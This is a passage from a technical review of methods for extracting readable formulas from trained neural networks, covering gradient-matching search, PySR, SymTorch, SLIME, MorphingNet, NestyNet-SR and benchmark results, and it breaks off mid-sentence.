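| Row | g | f | ∇g | ∇f | Normalised gradient of g and f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| (−1, −2) | 2 | 6 | (−2, −1) | (−10, −5) | (−0.89, −0.45) |

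The two parts of f join smoothly, because the slope of g + g² is 1 where g is zero. The square of possible rows is compact and simply connected, so the example meets all of Wetzel's stated conditions. The normalised gradients of f and g agree on every row, but f is not a function of g. A search would correctly return x₁x₂ as a perfect match for the gradients, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the neuron gives the two rows the same output.

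An older counterexample appears in *Functional relation between u(x,y,z) and v(x,y,z)*, a forum thread on the same mathematical question. The user andrewkirk used a function u with one upright bump and one inverted bump, and let v be its absolute value. The gradients of u and v point in opposite directions on the inverted bump, so Wetzel's rule would distinguish the two functions, but a measure that ignores the sign would not.

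A weaker result still holds near any row where g has a non-zero gradient. The row has a neighbourhood in which each level set of g is in one piece, so f is a function of g there. *Grad f is proportional to grad g*, another forum discussion, reaches the same conclusion from the fact that the two functions have identical level surfaces. The result extends to the whole of D if any two rows with the same value of g can be joined by a path on which g stays constant. This condition holds for x₁² + 2x₂² on a region bounded by one of the function's level ellipses, and for the area of plots whose width and depth vary freely between positive limits. It fails for x₁² + 2x₂² on a disc or a square around the origin, because the edge cuts the largest ellipses into separate arcs, and f could have a different value on each arc.

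Patel and Wetzel acknowledge that a search may match the true concept only up to a "piecewise invertible transformation", though they did not see this in their experiments. A scatter plot of the neuron's values against the formula's values reveals the problem. If f is a function of g, the points lie on one curve, but in the product example they split into two branches. Patel and Wetzel drew such plots but describe them as an optional illustration. The plots should be a standard check, since they require only the neuron and the formula.

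### What gradients cannot recover

Adding a constant to a function leaves its gradient unchanged, and multiplying the function by a positive number leaves the gradient's direction unchanged. For the plot network, whose output is wd − 6, a search using gradient directions can therefore recover wd, but not the threshold of 6 or whether the area is in square metres or hectares. It can still recover ratios between constants inside the formula, such as the 2 in x₁² + 2x₂², because they affect the gradient's direction.

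Recovering the threshold and the scale takes a second fit, whose only input is the formula's value g. One computes g for each row and graphs the neuron's output against it. In the register of plots, the areas are 4, 4, 8 and 8 and the outputs are −2, −2, 2 and 2. If the relation is a straight line, the output is g − 6, which crosses zero at 6. The permit decisions alone would allow any threshold between 4 and 8. If the relation is curved, the graph traces φ, and a smooth curve through the points is enough to reproduce the neuron's values even if φ has no formula.

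The same two stages can simplify the search for a formula with many constants. Wetzel gives the example of a network trained to predict

G = a / (exp(bx₁ + c sin(kx₂)) + 1).

The neuron's gradients identify z = x₁ + (c/b) sin(kx₂), which contains only the ratio c/b and the constant k. The remaining problem is to find G = a/(exp(bz) + 1) from the single input z. Udrescu and colleagues also reduce the problem to one input. When they find a matching function, they replace all the columns with its value and rerun their program on the one-column table.

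This method reveals little about a concept that depends on a single column. If a neuron stores some function of age alone, its gradient has one non-zero entry, which normalising turns into 1 or −1. Age, its square and its logarithm all give 1 on every row. The method can still show turning points. For the squared deviation of body temperature from 37 °C, the entry is −1 below 37 and 1 above it, but a measure that ignores the sign would miss this change too. The lost information matters little, because a plot of the neuron's activation against the column shows the whole function.

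### The units of the columns

Gradients also depend on the units of the columns. Changing depth from tens of metres to metres divides every derivative with respect to depth by 10, both for the neuron and for any candidate formula. Parallel gradients therefore stay parallel, but the angle between any others changes, and so does the penalty for a wrong formula.

At plot C, the gradient of the area is (4, 2) and the gradient of width plus depth is (1, 1). The squared distance between the normalised gradients is 0.10. With depth in metres, the gradients become (4, 0.2) and (1, 0.1), and the squared distance falls to 0.0025. The wrong formula now looks about 40 times better, because the derivative with respect to width dominates both gradients.

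A trained network's gradients are never perfect, so a poor choice of units can make the difference between two formulas smaller than the errors in the gradients. With perfect gradients, the correct formula would have zero error in any units. Dividing each column by its standard deviation gives the columns comparable weight. Subtracting the mean as well, which is common when training networks, would turn the area into a product of two sums and make the formula to be found longer.

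### Getting usable gradients from a network

In exact arithmetic, removing the final sigmoid would make no difference, because the sigmoid is itself an invertible distortion with a positive slope. The only reason to remove it is rounding error. Wetzel advises against sigmoid and tanh activations in the hidden layers for the same reason.

ReLU causes a different problem. A network with ReLU activations is made up of flat pieces, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges. Suppose such a network approximates x₁² + 2x₂² with straight segments that meet at whole numbers. For all rows with both columns between 1 and 2, its gradient is (3, 6), but the true gradient is (2, 8) at the row (1, 2) and (4, 4) at (2, 1). More neurons make the pieces smaller, but the jumps remain. ELU equals eˣ − 1 for negative inputs and x for positive ones. Its slope approaches 1 from both sides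 of zero, so its derivative doesn't jump. Of the activations Wetzel compared, ELU gave the gradients with the fewest numerical artefacts.

Udrescu and colleagues also warn against ReLU for their test of whether a ratio of derivatives splits, but they use tanh in all four hidden layers. Their test differentiates the ratio again, and ELU's higher derivatives jump at zero. The best activation therefore depends on how many derivatives a method takes.

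Accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate gradients. If a network outputs g + 0.01 sin(100x₁), its values are never off by more than 0.01, but its derivative with respect to x₁ can be off by 1. At the row (1, 1), where the correct gradient is (2, 4), the network could give anything from (1, 4) to (3, 4). Normalising makes this worse because it gives every row equal weight, including rows whose gradient is so small that its direction is mostly error. Patel and Wetzel divide by the gradient's length plus a small constant, which prevents division by zero and shortens the vectors of such rows.

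Wetzel also drops rows where the full network outputs less than 0.0001 or more than 0.9999. The sigmoid was almost flat for these rows during training, so training had little effect on the shape of the latent model there. Removing the sigmoid afterwards does not make these rows reliable. In the plot network, the cut-off removes plots larger than about 1,520 square metres.

This filter leaves only the rows on which the network is less certain, so the formula describes the network near its decision boundary and may not describe its most confident decisions. If the classifier is very accurate, few rows may remain. Wetzel's procedure allows unlabelled rows to be added, because the network's gradient can be computed without labels, but the experiments did not do this. The added rows need to resemble real ones, for the same reason that Pendyala and Choi's independent draws failed on the census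 table.

### Categorical columns

Most business and medical tables contain categories, such as occupation, diagnosis or sex. Wetzel notes that such data may violate the method's assumption that the region of possible rows is simply connected. Wetzel expects the method to remain a good approximation when its assumptions fail, which is too optimistic for categories.

Let s be 0 for clay and 1 for sand, and suppose a network outputs wd(1 + 3s) − 6. A plot then needs more than 600 square metres for a permit on clay and more than 150 on sand. A second network outputs wd(1 + 3s²) − 6. The two networks give the same output for every possible plot, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, but their gradients with respect to s differ.

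| Plot | Output of both networks | Gradient with s | Gradient with s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (sand) | 26 | (16, 8, 24) | (16, 8, 48) |
| D (clay) | 2 | (2, 4, 24) | (2, 4, 0) |

The third entry is the derivative with respect to soil. It measures what happens when a plot becomes slightly sandier, but s is never between 0 and 1 in the data, so training does not determine this slope. A search that includes this entry is partly fitting an arbitrary value.

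Leaving the soil entry out creates the opposite problem. The remaining entries are parallel to the gradient of the area, (d, w), on both soils, so the search would return wd without revealing that the network requires four times as much land on clay. The rows for sand and clay form separate regions with no path between them, so step 2 of Wetzel's proof cannot be carried out for two plots on different soils. UC Riverside's *Connectedness and partial differentiation* gives the simplest case of this failure, in which a function with zero gradient everywhere is constant on a connected region but can have a different constant value on each piece of a disconnected one.

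Replacing the derivative with the actual change from clay to sand does not solve the problem either. The distortion cancels only for very small changes, over which φ is nearly a straight line. For plot D, switching to sand raises wd(1 + 3s) from 8 to 32, a change 12 times its derivative with respect to width. For the logarithm of wd(1 + 3s), the ratio is about 5.5. The two functions carry the same information, but they would look different under this comparison.

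A more promising approach is to handle each category separately and compare the results. Udrescu and colleagues designed a test for numerical columns that also suits this approach. It checks whether a group of columns affects the output only through a single quantity h. If so, the direction of the gradient over those columns doesn't depend on the values of the others. The test holds the group fixed, substitutes values of the other columns from other rows, and measures how much the direction varies. It needs no derivative with respect to the other columns, so those columns can be categorical. It also needs no formula for h, so one can run it before a slow search.

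For a plot 20 metres wide and 40 deep, the direction over width and depth is (0.89, 0.45) on both clay and sand. If the two soils also agree for other plots, one search can find the area, and a separate one-input fit for each soil can then find the thresholds of 6 and 1.5. Separate fits become impractical with many categorical columns, because ten yes-or-no columns already allow 1,024 combinations, and many of them will have too few rows for a fit.

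A concept defined only by categories, such as "married and self-employed", has no gradient to match, so the true-or-false conditions and short rules of the earlier methods suit it better than a formula recovered from gradients.

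## Searching for the formula

Gradients can show whether a formula carries the same information as a neuron, but someone still has to propose the formula, and there are too many candidates to try one by one. In *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) count about 10³² ways to fill in a physics equation with 40 symbols, even if the arrangement of the symbols is already fixed. A search program therefore needs a way to build on formulas that are partly right.

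### Expression trees

Search programs store a formula as an expression tree. The leaves are columns and constants, and every other node is an operation on the one or two nodes below it. The formula for the area of a building plot, w × d, has three nodes, with the multiplication at the top and w and d below it. If the program can write squares only as products, x₁² + 2x₂² has nine nodes.

The usual measure of complexity is the number of nodes, though some programs give more weight to operations that are harder to read. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) counts a sine or an exponential as three nodes by default. Formulas for the same function can have very different counts. The hand-made network for building plots computes ((w + d)(w + d) − (w − d)(w − d))/4 before it subtracts the threshold. This formula has 17 nodes, although it equals w × d, which has three.

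A short formula can still be hard to understand. Wetzel gives the example of λ = h/p, one of the simplest equations in physics, which means little to a reader who does not know that it assigns a wavelength to an object with mass.

The user also has to choose the operations. Wetzel allowed addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine and the exponential, in trees of up to 30 nodes. If the right operation is missing, the search can return only an approximation. In *MorphingNet*, Gao, Yi and Sun (2026) cite an equation for friction in pipes whose exact solution needs a rarely used function called Lambert W. A search without that function returned approximations built from logarithms. But each added operation multiplies the number of possible trees, so the user cannot include every one. SRBench, the standard benchmark for these programs, gives every method the operations that its test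 equations need, which is not possible when the concept's formula is unknown.

### The Pareto front

Larger trees can fit more closely, so a search returns a list of formulas instead of just one. The Pareto front consists of the formulas that no other found formula beats on both simplicity and accuracy. The program keeps the most accurate formula of each size unless a smaller one is at least as accurate.

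Tan and colleagues show such a front for part of a network that predicts the motion of particles under an inverse-square force. This part computes numbers from the positions and masses of each pair of particles. In the table, Δx and Δy are the differences in position, r is the distance and m₂ is the mass of the second particle. The table leaves out constants that only scale or shift the result.

| Nodes | Formula | Error | Score |
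|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a constant | 0.0888 | – |
| 12 | Δx/r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m₂Δx/r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

Five more formulas, with 5 to 10 nodes, hardly improve on the constant. The score measures how much each extra node helps:

score = ln(previous error / this error) / (extra nodes).

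Going from 16 to 18 nodes gives ln(0.0260/0.0128)/2 = 0.35, the highest score, so the program recommends the formula with 18 nodes. This choice is sensible because an inverse-square force has components proportional to m₂Δx/r³ and m₂Δy/r³, and the network can store any mixture of the two. The formula with 20 nodes adds 0.06 to a mass for almost no gain. Tests with a known answer are needed to show whether the formula with the highest score is usually the right one.

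### Genetic search in PySR

The front above comes from PySR, a program by Miles Cranmer, who is also one of SymTorch's authors. It treats formulas as a population that evolves:

1. Start with several separate populations of formulas.
2. Draw a few formulas from a population, usually two, and rank them by a mixture of accuracy and simplicity. The best one wins with a fixed probability. Otherwise the next best gets the same chance.
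3. Copy the winner and mutate the copy by changing, adding or removing a node. Alternatively, cross it with the runner-up by swapping branches of the two trees.
4. Accept or reject the new formula, with a probability that depends on how good it is.
5. After a set number of these tournaments, simplify formulas (x + x + x becomes 3x) and tune their constants to reduce the error.
6. From time to time, move formulas from one population to another.

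A mutation can turn w + d into w × d, the area of a building plot. Crossing w × 3 with d − 1 also produces w × d if the 3 and the d change places. Letting the weaker formula win occasionally and keeping populations separate stop the search from filling up with copies of one early success. Tuning the constants matters because x₁² + 7x₂² fits badly until the program changes the 7 to a 2.

### Matching gradients

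PySR normally compares a formula's values with target values. Wetzel kept its search and changed the comparison:

1. For every row, compute the gradient of the neuron f with respect to the columns and divide it by its length. This happens once, before the search.
2. Let PySR propose a tree T.
3. Differentiate T with respect to the columns and evaluate the gradient on the same rows.
4. Divide each of these gradients by its length, unless it is zero.
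5. Average the squared distance between the two normalised gradients over the rows, and give PySR this number as the error of T.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, and return the Pareto front.

PySR's standard form accepts only one target number per row, but a gradient has one number per column, so Wetzel had to program the comparison separately. The search returns T itself, not a formula for the gradient.

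The squared distance depends only on the angle θ between the two gradients. If a and b are vectors of length one, then

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = 1 + 1 − 2cos θ = 2 − 2cos θ.

The error is 0 for parallel gradients, 2 for gradients at right angles and 4 for opposite ones. For an angle of 5°, the cosine is 0.9962 and the error is 0.0076. For small angles, the error is close to θ² in radians, so halving the angle divides the error by about four.

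The register of four plots shows how this ranks candidates. The neuron outputs wd − 6, so its gradient is (d, w).

| Candidate | Nodes | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1.00 |
| w | 1 | 0.49 |
| w + d | 3 | 0.12 |
| w × d | 3 | 0 |
| w × d − 6 | 5 | 0 |

The Pareto front contains w and w × d. It excludes the sum w + d, which fits all four permit decisions as well as the area w × d does and is the same size, but matches the gradient less closely. It also excludes the threshold of 6, which adds two nodes without changing the gradient.

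Step 3 works only if the candidates are differentiable, because it uses their derivatives with respect to the columns to measure how good each tree is. A candidate such as "width is above 3" has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so it gets an error of 1, the same as a constant. The search therefore can't identify a true-or-false concept, even if the neuron's output tracks it closely. PySR doesn't use these derivatives to move from one tree to the next. It can't use gradient descent to choose a formula's structure, because changes such as replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign are discrete, so the error has no derivative with respect to the structure.

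### Fitting a component's values

The older approach is to find a formula that reproduces the network's outputs. In 2019, Alaa and van der Schaar introduced symbolic metamodels, which approximate a trained model with Meijer G-functions. These functions reduce to many familiar formulas depending on their parameters, so the search for a formula becomes a search for parameter values. According to Wetzel, the successful examples of this approach explained networks with only one or two input variables.

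A formula that copies values has to reproduce the distortion as well as the concept. For a neuron that outputs ln(1 + x₁² + 2x₂²), this takes only three extra nodes (the logarithm, a plus sign and the constant 1), but most distortions have no short formula. However, a good fit to the values also captures the threshold and the scale, which a good fit to gradient directions does not. Fitting values also requires no gradients, so it works for boosted trees or any other program that turns inputs into numbers.

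SymTorch applies this approach to parts of networks. The user wraps a component of a network written in PyTorch, a standard programming library, and runs data through it. SymTorch records the component's inputs and outputs, and PySR searches for a formula for each output. The user can then replace the component with a formula from the front and train the rest of the network further to compensate for the formula's errors.

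Searching for a formula works best if the output already has a meaning. Tan and colleagues trained a network on ten temperatures along a rod at different times, with a penalty for violating the heat equation. The network's output was a temperature, so there was no distortion to remove. They computed this output at 5,000 points, and PySR returned sin(3.144x)·e^(−1.981t). The exact solution is sin(πx)·e^(−1.974t).

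Whether a search finds the right formula inside a network depends on how the network arranges its quantities. For the particle network, Tan and colleagues tried four force laws and searched for formulas for two numbers per network. When the component could pass on 100 numbers for each pair of particles, PySR found the right form of the force in four of eight cases. When it could pass on only two, the number needed to describe a force in a plane, PySR succeeded in all eight. Some of these formulas included a small stray constant or only one of the plane's two directions. The two designs had similar prediction errors, so the narrow layer made the network easier to explain with little loss of accuracy.

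Splitting a network into components also shortens the search. If the full formula has an inner and an outer part, with 1,000 candidates for each, searching for both at once requires checking up to a million combinations, compared with 2,000 candidates when searching for each part separately.

Another experiment shows that replacing a component can separate the goal of describing the network from that of describing the world. The data had ten columns, all mixtures of three hidden quantities that followed the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos. The network reduced each row to three numbers, and a component then predicted how these would change. Replacing this component with three formulas nearly doubled the squared error on a later stretch of the same trajectory, from 8.2 to 15.7. Further training of the other layers lowered it to 12.7. But across 200 trajectories with new starting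 points, both versions with formulas predicted much better than the original network. The formulas modeled the system better, but they can't have described the component accurately where they outperformed it.

Tan and colleagues also replaced four of the 28 feed-forward layers in a small language model with formulas to speed it up. This made the model 9.8% faster but less accurate. The formulas explain little, because their inputs are 32 unnamed statistical summaries of the layer's activations.

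### Explaining one row with SLIME

A network may be too complicated for any short formula to describe it everywhere. LIME, a common method for explaining single predictions, approximates the network near one row with a weighted sum of columns. SLIME, which Fong and Motani proposed in 2025, replaces the weighted sum with a formula. SymTorch's version looks for the formula s that minimises

Σ π(z)[f(z) − s(z)]² + M Σ [f(z) − s(z)]².

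The first sum runs over artificial rows scattered around the row of interest, each weighted by π(z), which decreases with distance from that row. The second runs over the nearest real rows, and M sets how much weight they get.

Tan and colleagues compared the two methods on eight tables. They trained a network on each table, chose five rows at random and tested both explanations on 500 new artificial rows in the neighbourhood of each. The results below are averages for the six classification tables, and lower values are better. The divergence compares the explanation's class probabilities with the network's at the chosen row, and is zero if they are equal. The cross-entropy makes a similar comparison over the whole neighbourhood, but it stays above zero if the network is uncertain.

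| Table | Divergence, LIME | Divergence, SLIME | Cross-entropy, LIME | Cross-entropy, SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Wine | 0.92 | 0.00 | 1.36 | 0.33 |
| Breast cancer | 1.03 | 0.00 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| German credit | 1.32 | 0.00 | 2.11 | 0.51 |
| Adult | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 3.72 |

LIME had the lower average cross-entropy on Adult, although Tan and colleagues state that SLIME did better on every measure. Most of the difference in cross-entropy comes from one row, where SLIME scored 15.94 and LIME 1.17. On another Adult row, LIME matched the network's probabilities almost perfectly, while SLIME's divergence was 0.68.

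The other two tables involve predicting a number, so the measure is R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an explanation no better than a constant. On California house prices, the average was −36.4 for LIME and 0.12 for SLIME. On concrete strength, the averages were −20.1 and 0.22. LIME's scores are suspiciously low, because a weighted sum fitted to a few hundred rows from the test neighbourhood could always fall back on a constant and should therefore score about zero or better. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings, which probably fitted it to a different neighbourhood. Part of the gap therefore reflects the settings rather than the advantage of formulas over weighted sums.

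SLIME's own scores on these two tables are also modest, and its formulas are not always readable. One formula for an Adult row is the reciprocal of nested sums and products of nine columns. Three of the five house-price formulas contain median income divided by average household size, a ratio that a person could name. But the simplest of these three, which also contains the number of rooms, has an R² of −0.17, so it is weak evidence that the network computes this ratio.

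### Networks that double as formulas

Genetic search has to jump between formulas because operations are discrete. An alternative is to build a network out of operations and use ordinary training to select which of them remain. Equation-learner networks, which date from 2016, have neurons that compute sines, products and other chosen functions. A penalty pushes unneeded weights to zero, and the remaining connections define a formula.

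Suppose one neuron multiplies two weighted sums, (a₁w + b₁d)(a₂w + b₂d). If training sets b₁ and a₂ to zero, the neuron computes a multiple of the area, wd. Training can therefore select w², wd or d² by gradually changing four weights.

Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026), in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, prove when such networks can recover a law for how a system changes over time. If the network can express a law that fits, then as the measurements become complete and noise-free, the best weights converge to a law that fits them and has the smallest possible penalty. This is the true law only if the measurements rule out every other law the network can express. Real tables are incomplete and noisy, and training may not find the best weights.

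The LIES network goes furthest in limiting its building blocks. In *Sparse Interpretable Deep Learning with LIES Networks for Symbolic Regression*, Montazerin, Al Aawar and colleagues (2025) use only four neurons per layer: a logarithm, an identity (which passes its input on unchanged), an exponential and a sine. The network multiplies w by d by adding their logarithms and taking the exponential of the sum, since wd = exp(ln w + ln d).

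Most of the work is removing parts the formula doesn't need. An exponential neuron whose incoming weights are all zero still passes on a constant, because e⁰ = 1, so Montazerin and colleagues remove whole neurons as well as single weights. They then delete weights that barely affect the output, round the constants in the resulting formula and fit them again. Products that involve sines are hard to learn, because sines can be negative and logarithms of negative numbers remain a problem.

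Kolmogorov–Arnold networks start with an adjustable curve on each connection instead of a list of functions. Each curve is a spline, made of short polynomial pieces. To compute the area, the curves from w and d could take the shape of logarithms, and a later curve could take the shape of an exponential. After training, the user replaces each curve with the named function it most resembles. This step reduces accuracy. In a comparison by Gao and colleagues, the typical error rose from 0.0049 with the splines to 0.015 with the formula.

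Gao and colleagues designed MorphingNet so that every adjustable curve is already a formula. One type of neuron computes

P(z) / (1 + Q(z)²),

where z is a weighted sum of columns and P and Q are polynomials with trainable coefficients. The denominator is never below 1, so the neuron can't divide by zero. The other type uses complex numbers to move smoothly between exponentials, sines, damped oscillations, powers and logarithms. The network can also multiply two weighted sums.

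The trained network is already a formula, but usually a very long one. For example, a rational neuron cannot express a sine exactly, so it approximates one with many constants. A second program then tries to replace parts of the formula with familiar functions and keeps a replacement only if the error stays within a fixed limit. In one case, this reduced a formula with 48 operations and 519 constants to 0.796·e^(z₂)·sin z₁, where z₁ and z₂ are weighted sums of a few of the table's 50 columns.

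MorphingNet is fast on large tables because it has no population of trees to evaluate. With a million rows, a typical run took 4.5 minutes on graphics processors, while Operon, a leading genetic search program, took 11.8 hours on ordinary processors.

### Splitting the problem with exact derivatives

NestyNet-SR, the program by Ibata and colleagues, makes the search smaller before it begins. It trains a network of its own, called a surrogate, to imitate the data, and uses the surrogate's derivatives to find out how the formula divides into parts:

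- If f = g(x₁) + h(x₂), the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is zero everywhere.
- If f = g(x₁)h(x₂), then f · ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ − (∂f/∂x₁)(∂f/∂x₂) is zero everywhere.
- If f depends only on a product of powers such as x₁²/x₂, the products of each column with its derivative keep the same ratio on every row, here 2 to −1.

The second expression is wd · 1 − d · w = 0 for the area wd, so the formula is a product. The network's actual output is wd − 6, for which the expression equals −6 and the test fails. Ibata and colleagues therefore also test for a product plus a constant. The constant is f − (∂f/∂w)(∂f/∂d)/(∂²f/∂w∂d), which equals −6 for every plot.

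These tests need accurate second derivatives, which ordinary networks rarely provide. Ibata and colleagues report that errors of about 10% make the tests unreliable. Their surrogate has an architecture that gives exact formulas for its derivatives. Its second derivatives were typically 780 times as accurate as those of a conventionally trained network. These formulas give the surrogate's exact derivatives, but only approximate those of the function behind the data.

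One test equation is μ√(B₁² + B₂² + B₃²). The product test separates μ from the other three columns. The gradient with respect to those three always points along (B₁, B₂, B₃), which shows that they affect the output only through the sum of their squares. This leaves two functions of one input each, which are easy to identify.

For parts it cannot split, NestyNet-SR, like Wetzel's search, looks for an inner formula without constants and ignores what an outer function does to it. In 2 sin(3x₀x₁ + 0.4) + 0.1x₂, the inner formula is x₀x₁. An ordinary search scores x₀x₁ poorly until it has also found the sine and its constants. NestyNet-SR fits the best polynomial, power, ratio, sine or exponential of x₀x₁ before scoring it, so the right product scores well as soon as the search finds it. Wetzel's normalised gradients remove the outer function whatever its shape, whereas this search can only remove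 one that resembles a function on its list.

### High accuracy and exact recovery

SRBench includes 130 problems from physics and the study of dynamical systems for which the correct equation is known. A formula counts as accurate if its R² on new rows is above 0.999. The results below are percentages of equations at four noise levels. MorphingNet's results are for its rational neurons, and the others are the benchmark's published results.

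| Method | No noise | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorphingNet | 97.0 | 96.8 | 96.3 | 70.1 |
| MRGP | 88 | 87 | 83 | 3 |
| Operon | 85 | 86 | 85 | 68 |
| AI Feynman 2.0 | 74 | 73 | 69 | 12 |
| GP-GOMEA | 71 | 72 | 72 | 67 |

MorphingNet leads clearly until the noise becomes strong, when its lead over Operon shrinks to about the size of the variation between repeated runs. But these figures don't measure how readable the formulas are. Without noise, MorphingNet's formulas had a median of 59 operations and 216 constants before the rewriting step.

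Exact recovery is a stricter standard, and Gao and colleagues tested it only on synthetic tables they created. After rewriting, 96 of 138 formulas were exactly right. All 96 were among the 104 whose functions were all on the rewriting program's list. The program recovered none of the other 34, which contained two special functions missing from the list, although its approximations were off by less than a millionth.

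Montazerin and colleagues tested LIES on 61 of the 100 physics equations in an older collection, leaving out equations with more than four columns and those with sines or cosines of negative inputs. LIES found the right formula for 30 of the 61 in at least one of three attempts. A formula counted as right even if it had an extra constant added to it or multiplied by it. On these 30, 98.9% of attempts gave the right formula, but only 88.9% had an R² above 0.99. The right structure therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy either, because a slightly wrong constant can spoil the predictions.

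NestyNet-SR recovered all 120 equations in its physics benchmark exactly, using 2,000 training rows and 2,000 validation rows per equation. Ibata and colleagues believe this is the first perfect result. NestyNet-SR took a median of six minutes per equation on a single processor core and did not need the search for inner formulas. Given exact values and gradients of the true function, that search alone solved 88 of the 115 equations with up to six columns.

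The task was easier because the program knew the physical units of every column and the data had no noise. Knowing the units rules out formulas that add a length to a time, but many columns in business or medical tables, such as a credit rating or a number of children, have no units that would help. When noise was added at 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the output's standard deviation, the default version recovered 105, 94 and 56 of the 120 equations. Combining proposals from several samples of the data raised the last figure to 62 but required five to eight times the computation.

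These recovery rates do not rank the methods, since each comes from a different set of equations with different help.

### Explaining a given network or learning a new one

Wetzel's gradient search, symbolic metamodels, SymTorch and SLIME are meant to describe a trained model. Equation learners, Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, LIES, MorphingNet and NestyNet-SR learn from the data instead. Their formulas may be excellent models, and in all five methods except NestyNet-SR, the final formula is the model, so it can't misdescribe it. But none of the five shows how a different network trained on the same table makes its predictions. The formula and that network can differ, as Wetzel's table with two equally useful products illustrates.

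One can apply a method of the second kind to an existing network by replacing the labels in the table with a neuron's outputs. The formula then describes that neuron, including its distortion.

NestyNet-SR's tests would fail badly if applied directly to the derivatives of a neuron in a ReLU network. The network is piecewise linear, so the mixed second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and every neuron would pass the test for a sum, even one that follows the area of a plot (length times width). One would first have to train a smooth surrogate on the neuron's outputs and apply the tests to that. The surrogate adds errors of its own, so one would also have to check the resulting formula against the neuron itself.

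## Tests in which the true formula is known

A formula recovered from a network is hard to check when nobody knows what the network has learned. Researchers therefore generate tables from a formula they have chosen, train a network on them, and test whether a method can recover the formula.

### How such a test works

For the register of building plots, a test would have five steps:

1. Choose a formula and a threshold, such as w × d and 6.
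2. Generate many rows of widths and depths, and label each row by whether w × d is above 6.
3. Train a network on the rows and labels.
4. Run the explanation method on the network without showing it the formula.
5. Compare the formula it returns with w × d.

Pendyala and Choi tested concept vectors on a synthetic table whose labels were set by a known formula, the sign of a product. SRBench uses no neural network and runs the search program directly on the data.

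The chosen formula can also contain known intermediate quantities. SymTorch's *Pruning Demo* generates 10,000 rows with five columns and labels each row with 2.5x₀² − 1.3 sin x₄, plus noise. A good method should find the two intermediate quantities, x₀² and sin x₄, and ignore the other three columns.

The comparison in step 5 needs a rule, because the same function can be written in many ways. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that search for equations, takes the difference and the ratio of the two formulas and accepts a match if either simplifies to a constant. The algebra program may fail to simplify an expression, so it can miss a true match, but it never accepts a false one. A second, numerical check computes the difference and the ratio at 1,000 random points and tests whether either barely varies. This check can accept a false match but doesn't miss a true one, so the real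 recovery rate lies between the two results. On average, the algebra took 2.55 seconds and the numerical check took 0.03 seconds.

Both checks are too strict for a concept that a neuron stores in distorted form, since they would reject (wd)² as a match for wd. A fairer check asks whether the gradients are parallel. For two columns, this means that

(∂f/∂x₁)(∂g/∂x₂) − (∂f/∂x₂)(∂g/∂x₁)

is zero on every row. For wd and (wd)² it is d · 2w²d − w · 2wd² = 0. For wd and w + d it is d − w, which is zero only for square plots.

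### Recovering five decision formulas

Wetzel ran the gradient search on networks trained on data from several known formulas. Each table had 10,000 rows and 1% random noise. The networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, and training penalised large weights and switched off a random 20% of the hidden neurons at each step. All the true formulas fit within the search's 30-node limit and use only the operations the search was allowed, so it could always have reached the right answer.

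The results of the first five experiments are below. The search does not recover the thresholds.

| Experiment | True formula | Threshold | Recovered formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² | 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² |
| 2 | x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² | 5 | 0.712x₁ + x₂ (sign corrected) |
| 3 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) | 1 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) |
| 4 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ | 1 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃ (after rescaling) |
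| 5 | x₁ exp(−0.5(x₂² + x₃²)) | 0.2 | x₁ exp(−0.479(x₂² + x₃²)) |

In the first six experiments, Wetzel counts four exact recoveries and two very good approximations. The approximations are experiment 2 and experiment 6, where a subtraction replaced a division. The four recoveries are exact in the form of the formula, but the constant in experiment 4 is 0.5% too small and the one in experiment 5 is 4% too small. Relabelling the output cannot correct either constant, because both affect the direction of the gradient.

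Another weakness of experiment 5 is that the correct formula was in a flat part of the Pareto front, with little to distinguish it from its neighbours. In most of the experiments, the correct formula was where the error fell most steeply, so a user could have picked it out without knowing the answer.

It is surprising that the method works, because a label shows only which side of the boundary a row is on. In experiment 1, the network could have learned (x₁² + 2x₂² − 1)(1 + x₁²). This has the same sign as x₁² + 2x₂² − 1 on every row, so it classifies them all correctly, but away from the boundary its gradient points in a different direction. The trained network's latent output was instead almost a linear function of x₁² + 2x₂². Wetzel asked why a neuron should contain the concept far from the boundary, but left the question open.

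### Experiment 2 by hand

The published formula for experiment 2 is −0.712x₁ + x₂. Wetzel divides it by 0.712 and squares it to get x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂², which is close to the true formula. But these steps give a middle term of −2.81x₁x₂, not +2.81x₁x₂. The minus sign in the published formula appears to be a mistake, since 0.712x₁ + x₂ would give the printed result.

The gradients support this correction. The true formula has the gradient (2x₁ + 3x₂, 3x₁ + 4x₂). When both inputs are positive, the first entry divided by the second is always between 2/3 and 3/4. For the corrected formula, this ratio is always 0.712, so its gradient is within 1.8° of the true one. Its error is below 0.001 on a scale from 0 (parallel) to 4 (opposite). With the minus sign, the error would be about 1.3.

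A close match is still not an equivalent formula. The true formula factors into (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂). The two factors differ, so it isn't a perfect square, and no relabelling can turn a weighted sum into it. The test for parallel gradients gives

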